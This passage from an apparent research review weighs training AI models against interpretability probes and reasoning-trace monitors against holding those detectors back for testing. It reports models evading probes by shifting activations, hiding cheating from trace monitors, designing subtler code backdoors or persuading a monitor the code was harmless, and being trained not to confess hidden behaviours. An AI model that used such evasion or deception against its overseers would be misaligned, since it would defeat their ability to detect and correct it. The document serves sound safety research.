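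Steering can also have side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination. Steering only partly suppressed these traits, and it also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while hallucination remained at 77%. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering against sycophancy raised that rate from 8% to 12%. General ability barely changed, so a developer who tested only that would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single run.

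### Comparing the experiments

The experiments that grade activations differ in three ways that affect how we should read them.

| Experiment | Did training reward the misbehaviour? | Did gradients pass through the probe? | What checked the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, preference training | No | No | The text classifier, plus held-out and retrained probes |
| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | Yes, by training on toxic comments | Yes | The same |
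| Cundy and Gleave | Yes, if the detector missed the lie | No | GPT-4o, which agreed with human judgments 91% of the time |
| Prasad and colleagues | No | No | Gemini, which had also labelled the probes' training data |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Yes, if the probe missed the cheating | No | An exact test for cheating, plus the probe run on the original model |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Only through the probe's errors | No | An exact arithmetic checker |

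Whether training rewards misbehaviour seems to matter most. Detection still worked well in the two experiments that didn't reward it, while both reinforcement learning experiments that did reward it produced evasion in at least some settings. Yeung and Ramaswamy also found that a probe's errors can create a reward for misbehaviour where there was none.

The table provides little evidence about the effect of passing gradients through the probe. Only one experiment did this, and none compared training with and without those gradients while holding everything else equal. Training in that one experiment had little effect on toxicity or detection, while Wong and colleagues found clear evasion without any gradient through the probe.

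A detector kept out of training may also have the same weaknesses as the one used in training. Wong and colleagues tested this with language models that judged the cheating model's output. After they trained the model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

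## When should developers train on internals, and when should they only test with them?

A developer with a good probe can train on its score or save the probe for testing the finished model. Doing both is hard, because a model trained to score well on the probe may do so whether or not its behaviour has improved. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves a model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

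### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz's rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) is that developers should train only on a model's output, never on the method the model used to produce it or on the findings of a technique for analysing that method. Developers use the technique to learn when the model is misbehaving, and training on its findings teaches the model to defeat it.

The rule is hard to follow strictly, because even fixing the training tasks that a monitor flags can shape the model. Mowshowitz quotes a joke by the researcher davidad whose point is that selection pressure remains even when the reasoning trace is shielded from gradients. Developers also have short-term reasons to break the rule. Training away the visible signs of a problem makes a model look better immediately, while much of the harm falls on other people later.

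Other writers set different limits on training. Byrnes accepts the rule for ordinary language models but makes an exception for designs where the reward can't directly change what the readout measures. The July 2026 post *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* treats penalties that pass no gradient through the probe as less of a concern, though Wong and colleagues' results are evidence against this view. John Wentworth goes further than Mowshowitz and, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, objects even to penalising bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

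### All training uses proxies

Wentworth's view applies to outputs too, which makes it harder to justify a ban that covers only training on internals. A human reviewer's rating of an answer is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and models learn to exploit it. Nanda argues that all training puts pressure on some proxy. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals, and thinks experiments should decide. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, for example, that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

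He also questions how much a ban would protect. Its supporters want to keep interpretability as an independent test, but in February 2026 he didn't trust any existing lie detector and thought Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports was still experimental.

Bronson Schoen replied that training on internals differs from training on outputs because it leaves less to check afterwards. After training on behaviour, a developer can still inspect the reasoning trace and the activations that produced it. If a developer trains on activations and no longer sees anything wrong, the problem may just be hidden there, with nowhere else left to look. Schoen therefore thinks it is essential to have a held-out detector, one that plays no part in training.

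This is a good answer to the claim that all proxies are alike, but it assumes that training either spoils all internals or leaves them all intact. Nanda disputes that. Non-linear probes may still work after linear ones stop working, and a probe for one concept may still work after training against a probe for another.

Schoen and Nanda also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. Nanda answered that concealment would be easy to demonstrate and that outside researchers could do it. They can do so on open models, but when OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally graded traces, outsiders had to rely heavily on what the companies chose to publish. This is a reason to put the burden on the company that does the training.

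### A test of refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested Nanda's worry that repeatedly refitting a probe during training would make a model's internals unreadable. It trained two models that complied with harmful requests, and separately trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest. The probe's score was the only signal about the desired behaviour, and gradients passed through the probe. A KL penalty limited other changes.

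Frozen probes failed quickly. The models moved their activations to the side the probe classified as safe and kept misbehaving. When the researchers updated the probes after every change to the model, harmful answers became much less common, honesty improved, and general ability stayed about the same. A new probe fitted to the finished model still detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original.

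This is evidence against an absolute ban and against Nanda's expectation. But nothing in the training rewarded the models for harmful or dishonest answers, so they had little to gain by hiding them. The training also sometimes changed their behaviour in odd ways. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to recognise and refuse dangerous requests.

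### Rejecting models or training them to pass

A developer can also use a detector to decide which models to keep. Matt MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this differs in kind from training on the detector.

Call a model misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose half of a company's candidate models are misaligned, and its detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100 candidates:

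| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 45 | 5 |
| Aligned | 2.5 | 47.5 |

If the company discards each flagged model and starts afresh until one passes, the chance that it ends up with a misaligned model is

5 / (5 + 47.5) ≈ 9.5%

Now suppose it trains the flagged models until they pass. If training fixes half of the 45 misaligned ones and teaches the other half to fool the detector, 22.5 remain misaligned, along with the 5 that passed from the start, for a total of 27.5%. If training fixes a fraction f, the percentage is 5 + 45(1 − f). To match the 9.5% from rejection, training has to fix about nine in ten of the flagged misaligned models.

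MacDermott explains the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob uses the same test but announces the prize and the phrase on a poster, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation beforehand and takes the money without needing to speak French.

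In MacDermott's example, 90% of candidate models are misaligned, the detector is right 90% of the time, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. Rejecting the models it flags raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 10% to 50%, while he expects training against the detector to leave that chance at about 10%. He concludes that training against a misalignment detector is doomed, but this assumes that f is close to zero, which is in dispute.

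A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, compares the methods using Bayes' rule:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] · odds(aligned)

In the first example, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rejection multiplies them by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Training on the detector reduces that factor to 1, because every model then passes, but it can improve the starting odds. Fixing half of the flagged misaligned models raises the starting odds to 72.5 to 27.5, or about 2.6 to 1.

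Rejection works less well when the detector is weak, so training can match it by fixing a smaller share of the misaligned models that are flagged. If the detector flagged only half of the misaligned models, rejection would leave 34% misaligned, and training would match this by fixing about 62% of the misaligned models flagged. But a weak detector is probably also easier to fool, so f may fall. Training can even make the starting odds of misalignment worse. The reply gives the hypothetical example of rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes, which a lying model can do more easily than an honest one that sometimes errs.

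Rejection also costs more in MacDermott's example. Only 18% of candidates pass, so the company needs 5.6 attempts on average to get a model that passes, compared with 1.9 in the first example. At the reply's figure of $10 billion per attempt, 5.6 attempts cost more than $50 billion.

Some options fall between training on internals and only testing with them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, deriving a principle from the description, and training the model on that principle. The developer could also repair the task that made cheating possible. The post predicts that these methods would cause less concealment than a penalty, but doesn't test this.

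### How repeated rejection can fail

The 9.5% figure assumes that candidates are independent. In practice the same people build them with similar methods, so one failure makes another more likely. Suppose the company doesn't know whether 10% or 90% of its candidates are misaligned, and considers the two equally likely. Half are still misaligned on average, but the number of rejections now affects how likely the next candidate is to be misaligned.

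| Rejections before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 48% |

A company that always continues until a model passes would end up with a misaligned model about 25% of the time, which is hardly better than the 27.5% from training. Rejection therefore keeps most of its advantage only if the company is willing to stop after one or two failures and change its methods.

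Changing training methods in response to the detector also selects for models it misses, even if no model is rewarded for passing. Suppose 1% of the company's training recipes produce only misaligned models, of a kind the detector misses 90% of the time. Models from the other recipes pass 52.5% of the time, as before. After each round, the company drops the recipes whose models failed and replaces them with copies of the ones that passed. The bad recipes grow from 1% of the total to 13% after five rounds and 69% after ten.

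*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares a similar cycle to natural selection. Training on interpretability removes the bad behaviours that interpretability can detect, further capabilities training creates new ones, and the undetected ones accumulate.

MacDermott accepts that a developer can overfit to a test used this way, but says this is usually much less of a problem in machine learning than training on the test directly. That seems right, since a company might try ten training recipes, while a single training run can take thousands of steps. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge's suggestion to examine a model more strictly the more rounds of adjustment it has been through. Millidge also suggests keeping some interpretability tools in reserve and abandoning the whole process if any of them detects a problem.

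### What developers say about grading traces

In its March 2025 work on monitoring, OpenAI recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning traces of leading models. This does not rule out weaker or less direct pressure. OpenAI also noted that if users can see the traces, their feedback will partly be feedback on the traces.

OpenAI also trains on traces through a method called deliberative alignment. It first trains a model to imitate traces that reason about OpenAI's safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that doesn't see the trace. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this is probably fine, because imitation gives a model little freedom to learn hidden reasoning. A commenter who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 model from before its safety training is less sure, because those versions' traces lacked the worst of the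 strange, repetitive language found in the finished model. The comparison doesn't show which part of the safety training was responsible.

Anthropic's position is known mainly second-hand. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had said it followed the same policy. The April 2026 post cites Anthropic's Sam Bowman as saying that the judge used in its alignment training isn't given the trace. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agreed that it is probably better not to optimise against traces, but warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of them. Both companies later broke the rule by accident.

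The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, published recommendations in January 2026 in an issue brief also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum asks developers to publish tests of how monitorable their models are and, all else being equal, not to train reasoning traces to "look nice". It doesn't recommend showing traces to the public, because that would create pressure to tidy them up. It acknowledges that process supervision, which grades the steps of a model's reasoning, might be worth some loss of monitorability.

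The brief tells developers to avoid training traces for purposes other than better outputs and actions. This wording leaves a large gap, because a developer who penalises a trace for mentioning cheating is also trying to get better actions. OpenAI's agent learned to hide its cheating under that same penalty.

The Forum also prefers architectures in which a model must write out long chains of reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. A company can therefore keep its promise not to grade reasoning traces and still make them less useful by changing the architecture.

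### Conditions for training on internals

These policies cover traces and give little guidance on when a developer may train on activations. In this section, a use of internals is legitimate if it produces the behaviour the developer wants and people can still check that it did. It doesn't have to pass the fairness test for ranking agents.

The developer should first keep an independent detector out of training. In the example where training fixes half of the flagged misaligned models, 27.5% of the resulting models are misaligned. If the company then rejects models using a second, equally accurate detector whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only 3.8% of those that pass are misaligned. Without training, the figure is 9.5% when rejecting with one detector and 1.1% when rejecting with both. But keeping a detector out of training doesn't make it independent, as Wong and colleagues found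 with their held-out judges. If every misaligned model that fools the first detector also fools the second, about 28% of those that pass are misaligned.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes an approach that might help: developers would train with tools that need little compute and test with different tools that need more, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a finished model. During training, the company wants to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. If a training text solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate, the developer could have the model learn the maths but not the style. Simply blocking the part of each update that teaches the style fails because the model learns it another way, so Goodfire looks for methods that don't work against the training signal. Goodfire admits that using separate tools for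 training and testing is still hypothetical, and that many tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to giving up the held-out detector if the training detectors are diverse enough. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden backdoors in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When the monitor also read the trace, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the code was harmless. Against both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped it. This result is encouraging, but a developer who trains on every available detector can't check whether it holds in a new case. Developers can also keep monitors in reserve by using a reward that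 needs none, like the one Bakker and Anwar propose for informative traces.

A held-out detector is also useless if nobody acts on its results. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings of a model's internals probably wouldn't convince enough people to take expensive measures, such as discarding a model. It adds that researchers could still use a detector to study ways of removing misalignment, even by training against it, and that this would work better with a more robust detector.

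The desired behaviour should also be easy to reach. The less reward a model loses by being honest, the higher f should be, so some problems are more suitable than others. Nanda expects little harm from using internals to teach a model a better coding style, and the April 2026 post is more favourable to training away careless work and reward hacking than scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers. A schemer may gain a great deal by staying hidden, so training on internals is riskiest where developers most need a working detector. It is hard to check in advance whether the desired behaviour is easy to reach, because developers often can't tell honest success from undetected cheating.

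Concealment should be rare when training starts. Training can still make a rare behaviour common, so the developer also needs to limit how far or how long the model trains. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by the research organisation FAR, in which models trained against deception probes learned both to shift their activations and to justify their cheating in writing. Combining a strong enough KL penalty with a strong enough probe penalty kept the models honest.

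It isn't clear whether developers should train on internals early or late. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that models early in training may be less able to fake good behaviour, so training on internals then could shape their values before those values settle. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that if a probe is used to penalise a concept, a model still in training can store that concept somewhere else. A finished model can't move it so easily, but might still avoid the penalty by relying on related concepts that the probe missed.

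Developers can estimate how easily a model could hide something by asking it to do so, as OpenAI did for reasoning traces. Models have since become better at this, so developers would have to repeat the test for each new model. They would also need a similar test for activations.

The developer should disclose what it trained on, because outside evaluators may otherwise treat a low probe score as independent evidence when the developer trained the model to produce it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would also require companies to run safety evaluations on the version from before this training, and to release that version as widely as the new one. Evaluating the old version gives a result that the training hasn't affected, but it can't show whether the training worked. Releasing the old version could also expose users to the fault the company was trying to fix.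 Disclosure alone doesn't reduce concealment, but it answers part of Schoen's complaint, since others can ask a company that has to describe the technique for evidence that it is safe.

Finally, the developer should measure how well its tools detect known misbehaviour after training, even if it used no readout in training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that researchers had deliberately trained to show the same unusual behaviour to the same degree. How easily interpretability tools could find the behaviour still depended substantially on the training objective and on how the training data was generated.

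*AuditBench* (2026) provides models with planted hidden behaviours, including some models trained not to confess when asked. A developer could train such models against one detection method, then measure how often the behaviour persists and how well the other methods still find it. The developer could use these results to estimate f and the independence of the held-out detectors, though the estimates might not carry over to misbehaviour that a model develops on its own.
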